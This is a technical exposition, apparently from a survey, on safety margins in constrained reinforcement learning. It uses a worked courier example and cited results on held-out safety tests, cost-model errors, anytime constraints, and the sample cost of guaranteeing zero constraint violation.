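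The Bernstein bound holds for a policy fixed before the data were collected. It becomes too optimistic if the same data help to choose the policy, as in the back-off loop that tests many policies and keeps one that passes. If the true costs of 100 candidates all exceed the limit, and each candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 99.4%.

With 100 candidates, the designer could require 99.95% confidence for each. For normally distributed errors, this doubles the margin from 1.64 to 3.29 standard errors. A neural network can represent far too many policies for this to be practical. Ensemble bounds have the same weakness, because the policy update favors actions with a low upper estimate, which tend to be those for which even the upper estimate is too low.

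The held-out safety test that Thomas and colleagues proposed in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) solves this by splitting the data in two. The algorithm uses one part to choose a single candidate policy and the other to calculate an upper bound on that policy's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. The chance of approving an unsafe policy stays at 5% or less however many policies the algorithm considered, because it tests only one of them.

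Training should aim for a limit lower than 25 so that the candidate has enough slack to pass the test. In the earlier test of 400 deliveries, the courier's measured average had to be below about 23.4. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true average must be about 22.1 or less. With 1,600 test deliveries, a true average of 23.5 is enough for the same chance. A candidate that fails needs new test data after retraining, because repeated tests on the same data would bring back the selection problem.

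If an older policy collected the held-out data, the test must also give more weight to episodes that are more likely under the new policy. These weights multiply across steps, so if the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of an episode's 100 actions, that episode gets a weight of almost 14,000. A few episodes can then dominate the average, and the bound becomes too wide to be useful. Running the new policy itself avoids the weights, but outside a simulator it exposes people to a policy that hasn't yet passed the test.

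Chittepu and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They train a model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on harm, then test it on held-out data. A learned cost model scores the harm, so the test accounts for sampling error in the scores but not for errors in the cost model.

Errors of that kind can be systematic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) considers cost models that learn from comparisons between pairs of episodes. Such a model can rank every episode correctly and still underestimate the average cost. For example, if four episodes truly cost 5, 10, 20 and 200, the model might assign them 5, 10, 20 and 40. The order is right, but the average is about 19 instead of 59. Running more test episodes would only give a more precise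 estimate of the wrong average. The paper changes the training objective to reduce this underestimate.

### A cost model that misses an event

For an agent that trains inside a learned model of the world, Shmueli and Shperberg derive a margin from the model's errors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and simulated runs of 14 steps, it is

margin = 13.1 × cost error + 83.2 × largest step cost × transition error

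The cost error, which is the average error in the predicted cost of a step, was only about 0.05 in the robot tasks. The transition error is the average gap between the real and predicted probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The upper bound computed for it from the training data was above 1, so it didn't narrow the range. Any transition error above 0.16 makes the margin larger than the largest possible gap between real and predicted cost over 14 steps.

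However, a margin was needed because the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. In the two settings for which Shmueli and Shperberg give figures, it did so by about a third. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that meeting a cost limit inside a model doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. It also cites a case in which explicit uncertainty estimates were an unreliable guide for planning.

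Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which the model misses a harmful event completely. An agent makes a single choice under a cost limit of 0. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The training data don't include the harmful event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent picks the unsafe action whatever the penalty weight on predicted cost, even if real costs keep raising that weight.

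An ensemble may not reveal the problem either. If every cost in the data is 0, all the critics can learn to predict 0 everywhere. The standard deviation of their predictions is then 0, and so is the upper estimate for any k. Critics with different starting weights might predict different costs for an action that is absent from the data, but this isn't guaranteed.

A margin as large as the missed cost would lower the enforced limit to −1. The unsafe action would then fail the test, but so would the safe one, because the model predicts a cost of 0 for both. The margin would keep the designer from approving the policy, but it wouldn't help the agent find a better one. To set the margin, the designer would also have to know the size of the missed cost, which can't be computed from the model's uncertainty.

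The Bernstein bound gives some protection against events missing from the data, because R is the largest possible cost, not the largest observed one. Suppose a collision would cost the courier 5,000, and 400 test deliveries pass without one. The second part of β is still about 108, so the policy can't pass the test under a limit of 25. Getting that part below 5 would take about 8,600 deliveries. This protection works only if the designer includes collisions when setting R and the courier records their cost when they happen. A longer test also can't account for harms that the cost function leaves out, such as blocked wheelchair ramps.

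## How much reward does a margin cost?

A margin m lowers the enforced limit from d to d − m. If V(d) is the best reward within a limit of d, the margin reduces the best reward by V(d) − V(d − m). V is concave and its slope at d is the Lagrange multiplier λ, so a small margin reduces the best reward by about λm. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes such a multiplier as the value of one more unit of a limited resource, but only for changes small enough that the slope stays roughly the same.

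For larger margins, λm is only a lower bound on the lost reward, because a concave curve never gets less steep as the limit falls. Each further unit of margin therefore reduces reward by at least as much as the one before.

Mixing policies gives an upper bound. An agent at the limit d can free m units of budget by switching to the safest policy with probability m/ζ, where ζ is the Slater gap. It then loses a fraction m/ζ of the difference in reward between its own policy and the safest one. Writing R for the reward of the safest policy,

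λm ≤ V(d) − V(d − m) ≤ m (V(d) − R)/ζ

The slope λ is therefore at most (V(d) − R)/ζ. For the courier, this bound is (7 − 4)/15 = 0.2, which equals λ, so a margin of 5 reduces reward by exactly 1 unit. A margin of 15 leaves only the slow route, and a larger margin leaves no policy that meets the enforced limit, as with AutoCost's negative limits.

With more than two routes the price can rise along the way. Suppose the side street, which earns 6.5, really does cost 20.

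| Margin | Best policy | Reward | Loss | Lower bound λm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% side street, 25% fast | 7.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Side street only | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 50% side street, 50% slow | 5.25 | 2.13 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 15 | Slow only | 4 | 3.38 | 2.63 | 3.38 |

Each of the first 5 units of margin lowers the reward by 0.175, because the courier replaces fast deliveries with side-street ones. After that, the courier has to replace side-street deliveries with slow ones, which lowers the reward by 0.25 per unit.

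Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, use a margin to guarantee zero violation when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. They show that a margin κ adds a loss of order κ/φ, where φ measures the available slack. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, so the total rewards of two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), and their Slater gap is at least φ/(1 − γ). By the mixing argument, the loss is at most κ times the ratio of these two bounds, which is 2κ/φ. With φ at 0.1, each unit of margin reduces reward by at most 20 units. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can guarantee zero violation if the problem has no slack.

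### Reading the price from a training run

Training an agent gives the designer an estimate of λ, but the estimate can be misleading. When the courier's limit is exactly 40, λ isn't unique, and training may end with λ at 0 even though each unit of margin would reduce reward by 0.2. With a limit of 50, the first 10 units of margin don't reduce reward.

The multiplier also equals the slope only once training has converged. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) train three cooperating agents to collect evidence for a language model from a network of linked facts, with separate budgets for interaction steps, text and changes to the evidence graph. They point out that the optimal multipliers predict how accuracy responds to each budget. In one test, though, the average latency cost was 0.738, above the budget of 0.7, and the agents satisfied the constraints in only 34% of cases. Because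 the cost was still over budget, the reported multiplier of 0.004 was probably below the true slope.

### The courier with a mistaken estimate

In the earlier example, the fast route has an estimated cost of 40 but a true cost of 48. The designers limit the estimated cost to 25 − m.

| Margin | Share of fast deliveries | Reward | True cost | Budget left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7 | 29 | −4 |
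| 3.16 | 39% | 6.37 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 33% | 6 | 22.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 17% | 5 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| 15 | 0% | 4 | 10 | 15 |

A margin of 3.16 is enough to remove a violation of 4. Each unit of margin moves one delivery in 30 from the fast route to the slow one, which saves 38/30, or about 1.27, units of true cost.

The reward falls from 7 to 6.37, but the courier could only earn 7 by breaking the limit. If the designers had known the true cost from the start, the best policy within the limit would also have earned 6.37. Only a margin above 3.16 gives up reward unnecessarily. At a margin of 10, the courier earns 1.37 less than it could within the limit and leaves 8.7 units of budget unused.

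A margin can't always recover the best reward. When the side street's cost was underestimated, lowering the limit earned the courier 0.9 less reward than correcting that one estimate.

### How large a margin is worth paying for?

The designers rarely know the error in advance, so treat the underestimate u as random. Suppose each unit of violation does harm h, measured in units of reward, and the margin doesn't affect u. The expected loss is

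λm + h E[max(0, u − m)]

A little more margin costs λ per unit whatever happens, but it prevents harm only if u is larger than m. The best margin balances the two:

P(u > m) = λ/h

Inventory managers use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when unsold goods and missed sales have different costs. With λ at 0.2 and h at 2, the designers should accept a 10% chance that the error exceeds the margin. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, that means a margin of 1.28 standard deviations. The table shows the result when the standard deviation is 4.

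| Margin | Reward given up | Chance of violation | Expected harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 4.0 | 0.80 | 16% | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| 5.1 | 1.03 | 10% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 6.6 | 1.32 | 5% | 0.17 | 1.48 |
| 8.0 | 1.60 | 2.3% | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| 12.4 | 2.47 | 0.1% | under 0.01 | 2.47 |

The total loss changes slowly near its minimum. Any margin between 4 and 6.6 gives a loss within 6% of the minimum, while having no margin more than doubles the loss.

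At the best margin, the loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so halving that standard deviation would save 0.70 units of reward per delivery, or about 700 over 1,000 deliveries. If the error comes from sampling, halving it requires four times as much data, and the designers can compare the expense of collecting that data with the reward saved.

If the estimates are biased, the margin must also cover the bias. For instance, selecting routes that appear to have low costs might make the policy's estimated cost 3 units too low on average. The best margin is then 3 units plus 1.28 standard deviations.

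The assumption that the margin doesn't affect the error is only approximately true. With the underestimated fast route, a unit of margin lowers the true cost by more than one unit. With the underestimated side street, raising the margin from 0 to 6 lowered the true cost by only 4.8, so the rule would give too small a margin.

Harm may also depend on whether a violation happens, not on its size. For example, a regulator might impose a fixed fine F whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. The best margin is then the point where the probability density of the error falls to λ/F. With a fine of 10 and the same errors as before, the best margin is about 7.2. With a fine below about 2, the designers would lose less by having no margin.

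### When nobody can put a number on the harm

It may be impossible to say how many deliveries are worth one near miss with a pedestrian, but a rough answer is often enough if errors are normally distributed. The last column of the table is for a designer who knows only the standard deviation of the error and wants a margin that works for every distribution with mean zero. It uses the same inequality that Mowbray and colleagues use for their initial back-offs.

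| Harm per unit, h | Allowed chance of violation, λ/h | Margin for normal errors | Margin for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.28 standard deviations | 3 |
| 20 | 1% | 2.33 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |

For normal errors, each tenfold increase in h adds about one standard deviation or less to the margin. When the shape of the error distribution is unknown, each tenfold increase roughly triples the margin. As the harm becomes more serious, the margin depends more on rare errors, which are the hardest to estimate from data.

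Designers can also work backwards from a margin to the harm it implies. With a standard deviation of 4, a margin of 10 leaves a 0.62% chance of a violation. That margin is the best choice only if h is about 32, which means one unit of excess cost is as bad as losing the reward from three fast deliveries. If this value of h seems far too high or too low, the margin is also too large or too small.

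When h is 0.4, or twice λ, the allowed chance of violation is 50%, so no margin is needed if the error is symmetric. When h is lower than that, following the rule means deliberately exceeding the limit. A designer who really gives harm so little weight should have chosen a higher limit.

If no amount of reward could justify the harm, λ/h is zero, and the margin has to cover the largest possible error. Robust predictive control can use such a margin because its designers assume a bound on the disturbance, but normally distributed errors have no bound. Even for finite h, the required margin may exceed the Slater gap. With a standard deviation of 4, an h of 2,000 requires a margin of 14.9, and the courier's gap is only 15. If the required margin is larger than the gap, the designers need a better estimate or a safer route.

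### What happens when experimenters vary the limit?

These formulas describe the best possible policies, and experiments show how trained agents compare. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) used CPO to train a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. On the way to the ball, the hand had to stay inside a narrow cylinder. It incurred a cost of 0.01 each time it broke one of the two conditions that define the cylinder. The cost limits were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, which allow about 50, 25 and 10 violations if costs are not discounted.

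The hand's cost stayed at each limit through most of training, so lowering the limit lowered the cost by the same amount. With a lower limit, the hand also needed more practice to learn the task. In a separate comparison with a limit of 0.25, the trained hand succeeded at least 95% of the time, as did hands trained without a constraint. At that limit, the constraint seems to have slowed training but reduced final performance little or not at all.

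Shrinking the cylinder had a similar effect. Jain and colleagues tried radii of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.03, and the smallest took far more samples to learn. In another test, they multiplied the cost of a violation and the cost limit by the same factor, up to a cost of 10 and a limit of 250. This scaling doesn't change the constrained problem, but training took longer with higher costs. Some of the burden of a constraint can therefore come from the learning algorithm, perhaps because its networks have to fit larger numbers, and the slope λ can't predict that part.

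The same cost limit can reduce reward only a little in one task and drastically in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports results for a uniform limit of 20 across six tasks, instead of limits chosen for each task. Reward fell to near zero in Push and Button for all four methods. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, achieved a reward of 23.5 in Goal but only 1.8 in Push and 2.6 in Button, although it used almost the whole budget in all three.

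Concavity suggests that the limit isn't the only cause of this collapse. A robot that stands still earns roughly nothing and incurs little cost. If some policy earned 20 at a cost of 40, tossing a coin to choose between that policy and standing still would earn about 10 on average, at an average cost of about 20. So either Push and Button offer little reward even at higher limits, or the trained agents fell well short of the best policy at a limit of 20. If the agents fell short, a designer could do better by training at a higher limit and mixing in a safer policy than by lowering the limit and retraining.

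The performance lost to a tighter limit also varied widely in other experiments. Zhao and colleagues report that a tighter limit on interaction steps reduced latency with little or no loss of accuracy. Back-offs in the chemical-process studies reduced the amount of product by between 2% and 22%, and the margin in Lim and Yoo's smallest parallel training runs nearly halved the reward. A designer can't assume that the loss measured on one task will apply to another, but training at two or three limits gives a rough estimate of how much reward changes with the limit in that range.

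### The price of robustness

In operations research, *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Bertsimas and Sim, studies the same trade-off in linear programmes with uncertain coefficients. Protecting a constraint against the worst value of every coefficient at once can be very conservative. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the designer choose a number Γ, and protect the constraint if at most Γ of its n uncertain coefficients take their worst values. If more of them change, the constraint may still hold. With independent, symmetric errors, the probability of a violation is at most

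exp(−Γ²/(2n))

Suppose the courier's estimated cost is the sum of 100 parts, each of which could be up to 0.1 too high or too low. Full protection needs a margin of 10, which reduces the reward by 2 units at a λ of 0.2. Setting Γ to 30 reduces the margin to 3 and the loss of reward to 0.6, and the chance of a violation is at most 1.1%. If h is 2, the designers can accept a 10% chance, so a Γ of 22 is enough. The margin is then 2.2 and the loss is 0.44.

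The saving comes from errors that partly cancel. If a shared mistake makes each of the 100 parts too low by 0.1, a margin of 3 leaves a violation of 7. A designer therefore needs evidence that the errors are independent before choosing a small Γ.

Robustness can also require little loss of reward when solutions almost as good as the original optimum are much less sensitive to the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found such solutions, which covered the worst case and gave up less than 1% of the objective, so the small loss didn't depend on errors cancelling.

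### Limits that apply to every episode

Everything so far assumes that the limit applies to average cost. An anytime constraint is stricter, requiring the total cost so far to stay within a budget B at every step of every episode. A car's fuel tank imposes such a constraint, since the car stops when the tank is empty, however little fuel it uses on average. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove that if designers lower the expected budget until no episode exceeds B, the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

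In their example, an episode has two steps. The first costs either 0 or B, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can do nothing or incur a cost of B for a reward of x. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward only if that cost was 0. Its total cost never exceeds B, and it earns x/2 on average.

A policy that ignores the first cost takes the reward with some fixed probability p. Its expected cost is B/2 + pB, so an expected budget of B allows p = 1/2. At that p, the policy also earns x/2 on average, but a quarter of its episodes cost 2B. Any p above zero exceeds the limit in some episodes, and forcing p to zero requires lowering the expected budget to B/2. The agent then earns nothing, and the loss of x/2 can be arbitrarily large because x can be.

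Both policies that earn x/2 have the same average cost, B, and differ only in which episodes incur it. A smaller average budget does not control which episodes those are. The margin of B/2 is the entire Slater gap, so only the safest policy remains feasible.

Under an anytime constraint, there may also be no well-defined loss of reward per unit of margin. If one action costs exactly B and earns x, and the other costs and earns nothing, then lowering the budget from B by any amount reduces the best reward from x to zero. Under an expected limit, the agent could still take the first action in most episodes. With deterministic policies, reward can drop suddenly even when the limit applies to an average. With a limit of 41, a courier restricted to one route takes the fast one and earns 10, but a margin of 2 forces it onto the slow route, which earns 4.

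McMahan and Zhu propose adding the cost so far to the agent's observed state. At each step, the agent may choose only actions whose highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the best policy without needing a multiplier or random choices. However, the number of possible running totals can double with every step, and exact planning took about a minute for an episode of only 15 steps. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, because choosing which actions to fit within the budget is a version of the knapsack problem. With two constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

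The problem becomes manageable if the agent rounds its running total down slightly at each step, so that many totals merge into one. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget, but it can overspend by a chosen amount ε because it underestimates its own cost. To prevent this, McMahan and Zhu plan with a smaller budget of B − ε, so ε is again a safety margin. Every episode is then guaranteed to stay within B, although the reward may be far from the best possible.

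In their experiments, this margin sacrificed little reward. They generated problems in which the agent could accept or skip an item at each step, with the item's reward and cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. They planned once allowing a 10% overspend, and once with the budget lowered enough to prevent any overspend. Across episodes of 10 to 50 steps, the two policies earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials. The first policy earns at least the optimal reward and the second earns at most that much, so both were near the optimum. The approximate method planned a 100-step episode in about two seconds. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later gave an efficient approximation algorithm for deterministic policies that covers both anytime and expected limits.

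Tracking the running total ensures that the agent spends its budget in the right episodes, but the agent also needs an accurate maximum cost for each action. If an action's assumed maximum is 10 and its true maximum is 12, an episode that seemed to fit the budget exactly can finish 2 over. The designers could add 2 to the assumed maximum, so that the agent takes the action only in episodes with enough budget left.

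## Can a margin shrink during learning without letting violations return?

An agent needs its largest margin early in training, when its cost estimates are based on little data. If the margin stays that large, the agent keeps giving up reward long after the estimates have improved. The margin can shrink safely only if it never falls below the error it has to cover. For problems with finitely many states and actions, researchers have proved how fast it may shrink, building on earlier proofs that use a fixed margin.

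### How a fixed margin gives zero violation

Suppose a learning algorithm comes with a proof that, with high probability, the true cost of its final policy exceeds the enforced limit by at most e. If the designer enforces d − m instead of d, then

J_C(π) ≤ d − m + e

Any margin m of at least e therefore keeps the true cost within d. The reward loss is at most proportional to m/ζ, as the mixing argument showed. More data makes e smaller, so the designer can choose a smaller margin and lose less reward. "Zero violation" in these proofs refers to the policy's expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

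The margin must also be small compared with the Slater gap ζ. Tightening the limit by m reduces the gap to ζ − m, which raises the largest value the Lagrange multiplier may need. For the courier, that bound is 6/15 = 0.4 without a margin, 0.8 with a margin of 7.5, and 6 with a margin of 14. A larger multiplier takes longer to find and can increase the error e, so the margin might never be large enough to cover the error. Vaswani and colleagues keep the margin below ζ/2, which at most doubles the bound.

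This recipe requires a known lower bound on ζ. Using too high a value can produce a margin that no policy satisfies, while too low a value is safe but requires a smaller margin and more data to justify it. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 from extra samples, though the number of extra samples also grows in proportion to 1/ζ².

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* uses a fixed margin with a simulator and a known gap. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, compared with a 32-fold increase for the earlier zero-violation method it cites.

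### Why offline learning needs a gap

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect more data where its estimates are poor. Chen and colleagues set its margin to 5φε, where φ measures the available slack. The reward loss from a margin m is of order m/φ, so this choice keeps the loss at order ε however small φ is. They assume the designer knows φ and that some policy well represented in the data has that much slack.

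The method cannot work without slack, meaning an option that costs less than the limit. Suppose the courier's limit is 25 and its dataset covers two routes, one costing exactly 25 and the other 25.5, but the designers don't know which is which. If single deliveries have a standard deviation of 20, then with 400 deliveries per route the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.4. The true difference is only 0.5, so the algorithm will often pick the wrong route. Any margin would rule out both routes, and mixing them would also break the limit. A third route that clearly costs 20 would solve the problem, because the courier could use it often enough to cover the uncertainty.

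A dataset large enough to separate 25 from 25.5 may still be too small to separate 25 from 25.01. Chen and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any number of samples N, some problem without a gap has an expected violation of at least order 1/√N. More data can shrink the violation, but no finite dataset guarantees that it is zero.

### How many more samples does zero violation need?

Vaswani and colleagues use the same algorithm whether or not they allow a small violation, but with a different limit in each case. The algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often in a simulator, builds a model from the results, and solves that model by dual ascent.

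If the policy is allowed to exceed the cost limit d by up to ε, the algorithm enforces a looser limit of d + 3ε/8. This keeps the best policy available even when the model overestimates its cost. Sampling error can add up to 3ε/8 and incomplete optimisation up to ε/4, so the total excess over d is at most ε.

If no violation is allowed, the algorithm needs a margin. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the mixing argument limits the loss from a margin m to about m/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss within ε, the margin can be at most about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The error in the estimated cost must be smaller still. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the algorithm needs more samples by a factor of about

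1/((1 − γ)²ζ²)

With γ at 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Slater gap ζ | Samples needed, compared with allowing a small violation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 100 times |
| 5 | 400 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times |

The matching lower bound rests on the same reasoning. An error of only ε(1 − γ)ζ in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the limit, and avoiding that policy can reduce reward by ε. An algorithm that can't detect such small errors therefore can't guarantee both safety and near-optimal reward.

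*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies agents judged by their long-run average reward and cost per step, without discounting. With S states and A actions, learning takes about SA(B + H)/ε² samples if a small violation is allowed. H measures how much the starting state can affect total reward before the long-run average takes over, and B bounds the expected time an agent spends in states it will eventually leave for good. Forbidding violations multiplies the number of samples by 1/ζ², again with a matching lower bound.

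This factor is the same as in the discounted case when the gap is expressed per step. With γ = 0.99, a discounted gap of 10 is equivalent to 0.1 per step, and both results give a factor of 100.

### When safe episodes offset unsafe ones

These guarantees apply to the policy that an algorithm returns at the end. An agent that learns by acting in the real world also causes harm along the way, and researchers add up its violations over T training episodes in two ways:

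weak violation = max(0, Σ_t (J_C(π_t) − d))

strong violation = Σ_t max(0, J_C(π_t) − d)

Here π_t is the policy in episode t. Weak violation lets slack in one episode cancel an excess in another, while strong violation counts only the excesses. The table compares them for four courier deliveries with a limit of 25.

| Policies used | Expected costs | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
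| Fast, slow, fast, slow | 40, 10, 40, 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Fast, slow, slow, slow | 40, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 15 |
| A fair coin chooses the route each time | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin picks the fast route 60% of the time | 28, 28, 28, 28 | 12 | 12 |

Dual ascent produced the first row when it kept switching between routes. In the second row, the courier leaves 30 units of its total budget unspent, as it might with a large margin, and still has a strong violation of 15.

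The first and third rows have the same expected number of trips through the square, so pedestrians are no worse off on average in the first. Strong violation matters more when a bad episode does damage that later good ones can't repair. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives stress on power-grid equipment and automated anaesthesia as examples.

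Strong regret similarly adds up how far each episode's expected reward falls short of the best reward possible within the limit. It leaves out episodes that earn more than that by breaking the limit.

A shrinking margin can control weak violation if the margins, summed over training, roughly match the summed errors. Suppose an algorithm's total excess over its enforced limits is at most 10√T after T episodes. A margin of 5/√t in episode t adds up to about 10√T − 7, so the margins cancel all but about 7 units of the excess, however long training lasts. The margin shrinks from 5 in the first episode to 0.05 in the 10,000th, and the lost reward also grows only as √T.

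*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of offsetting, according to Zuo and colleagues. Its method kept weak violation bounded with a regret of order √T. It doesn't bound strong violation, because the agent can still alternate between policies far above and far below the limit.

### A margin that covers the error in every episode

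To limit strong violation, the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately. Suppose the error in episode t is t^(−1/6) and the margin is 2t^(−1/2). The margin covers the error for the first eight episodes, but it shrinks faster than the error, so violations return from the ninth episode onwards. A margin of 2t^(−1/6) would always be large enough.

Zuo and colleagues build their algorithm, FlexDOME, on this idea. In each episode, it does the following:

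1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes. Where data are scarce, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost to encourage exploration.
2. It uses these estimates to predict the current policy's reward and cost.
3. It makes actions more likely if they have a high predicted value, which combines reward, priced cost and a bonus for randomness.
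4. It updates the price λ, using the stricter limit d − m.
5. It runs the policy and records the results.

The cost critics in the previous methods used high estimates where they were uncertain, but FlexDOME uses low ones to encourage exploration. Its margin therefore has to cover a deliberate underestimate as well as accidental errors.

The bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, prevents the agent from switching abruptly between policies. With a bonus of weight τ, the courier's best probability p of taking the fast route satisfies

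ln(p/(1 − p)) = (6 − 30λ)/τ

With τ at 1, the courier takes the fast route on 57% of deliveries at a price of 0.19, 50% at 0.2 and 43% at 0.21. Without the bonus, that share would fall straight from 100% to 0% as the price passed 0.2.

FlexDOME also shrinks the price slightly at every update:

new λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η(Ĵ_C(π) − (d − m))

The update then keeps the multiplier λ between zero and a cap that depends on the Slater gap. Shrinking λ makes old violations count for less, which further damps the oscillations, but it also introduces an error. The multiplier now settles when the estimated cost is d − m + τλ, which is τλ above the enforced limit. With τ at 1 and no margin, the courier's estimated cost would settle at about 25.2. A margin of 0.2 brings it back to 25.

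FlexDOME reduces the step size η, the weight τ and the margin as learning continues. Zuo and colleagues set η to t^(−5/6) and τ to t^(−1/6), then bound each source of error.

| Quantity | Shrinks roughly as | Size after 64 times as many episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Error left from the starting policy and price | t^(−1/2) | 1/8 |
| Error from taking steps of finite size | t^(−1/3) | 1/4 |
| Error from limited data | t^(−1/6) | 1/2 |
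| Error from regularisation | t^(−1/6) | 1/2 |
| Margin | t^(−1/6) | 1/2 |

The margin also includes a slowly growing logarithmic factor to match the error from limited data. With a large enough constant in front, the margin eventually exceeds the sum of the four errors. The proof rules out further violations after that point, so the total violation stops growing.

This lowers the agent's reward. The loss in episode t shrinks only as t^(−1/6), so the losses over T episodes add up to order T^(5/6). Training for 64 times as long only halves the bound on the average loss per episode.

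### How FlexDOME compares with earlier methods

Zuo and colleagues compare these rates with those of earlier methods. Müller and colleagues (2024) and Kitamura and colleagues (2024) also used regularisation and proved results for the latest policy. Three other methods have lower regret, but their guarantees cover only an average over all the policies used in training, which gives little information about the latest one. The final column shows how much the bound on strong violation grows if training lasts 100 times as long, ignoring logarithmic factors.

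| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Covers the latest policy? | Growth in violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods with guarantees for averages | √T | √T | No | 10 times |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Yes | 72 times |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | Yes | 52 times |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) | Constant, up to logarithms | Yes | About 1 |

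Before FlexDOME, Stradi and colleagues (2025) obtained a nearly constant bound on strong violation, according to Zuo and colleagues. That bound is for a different setting, in which an adversary may choose the losses, but the result covers only averaged policies and weak regret.

FlexDOME's guarantee for the latest policy is also narrower than it looks in the table. Zuo and colleagues prove that after enough updates, this policy has no violation and its reward is within order ε of the best. Halving ε takes at least 16 times as many updates. They also assume that the agent already knows the environment's transition probabilities, rewards and costs, so the proof doesn't cover the estimation errors that make a margin necessary.

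### The constants are enormous

A bound that doesn't grow with T can still be too large to be useful. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, training for 80,000 episodes. The constrained total in these problems can't exceed 5, but the margin in their theorem would be about 4,900 or more even in the last episode. No policy could satisfy a constraint tightened by that much.

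The proof limits violations only after the margin has shrunk to half the Slater gap or less, which would take more than 10^27 episodes in these problems. Until then, the bound assumes the largest possible violation in every episode, so an agent could break the limit as badly as possible in all 80,000 episodes without contradicting the theorem.

In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues therefore multiplied the margin by 0.00001. If the Slater gap had its largest possible value of 2.5, the margin would have shrunk from about 0.26 in the first episode to 0.05 in the last. They also multiplied the exploration bonus by 0.001.

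In the experiments, every step that earned a reward also counted against the constraint, so reward and safety conflicted directly. With these settings, FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero over five random seeds, while ordinary dual ascent and Kitamura and colleagues' method oscillated and kept accumulating strong violation. When the limit was fixed and known, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than Kitamura and colleagues' method. FlexDOME also kept violations near zero when the agent had to estimate the limit from noisy observations.

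Removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations, and raising the margin lowered violations but increased regret. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the results fully support their theory. The results do support combining a shrinking margin with regularisation, but the margin that worked was 100,000 times smaller than the one in the proof, so a designer would still have to tune its size by experiment.

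### From tables to neural networks

The sample bounds and the FlexDOME proof treat every state separately, so they don't scale to a robot with cameras, and neither does the linear programme. A neural network can generalise across states, but the guarantee then has to account for the network's approximation errors.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) extend the fixed-margin approach to policies with adjustable parameters, including neural networks. They report zero violation with a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many samples rather than four times as many. Even with more samples, the policy's reward can fall short of the optimum by an amount that depends on what the network can represent.

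The proof by Bai and colleagues assumes that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly with its parameters. Simple bell-curve policies can meet this condition, but networks built from ReLU units generally don't, because their gradients jump. The algorithm estimates cost from simulated episodes, and these estimates are correct on average. With a learned cost critic, the margin would also have to cover the critic's bias. Bai and colleagues tested the method only on a random CMDP, as a proof of concept.

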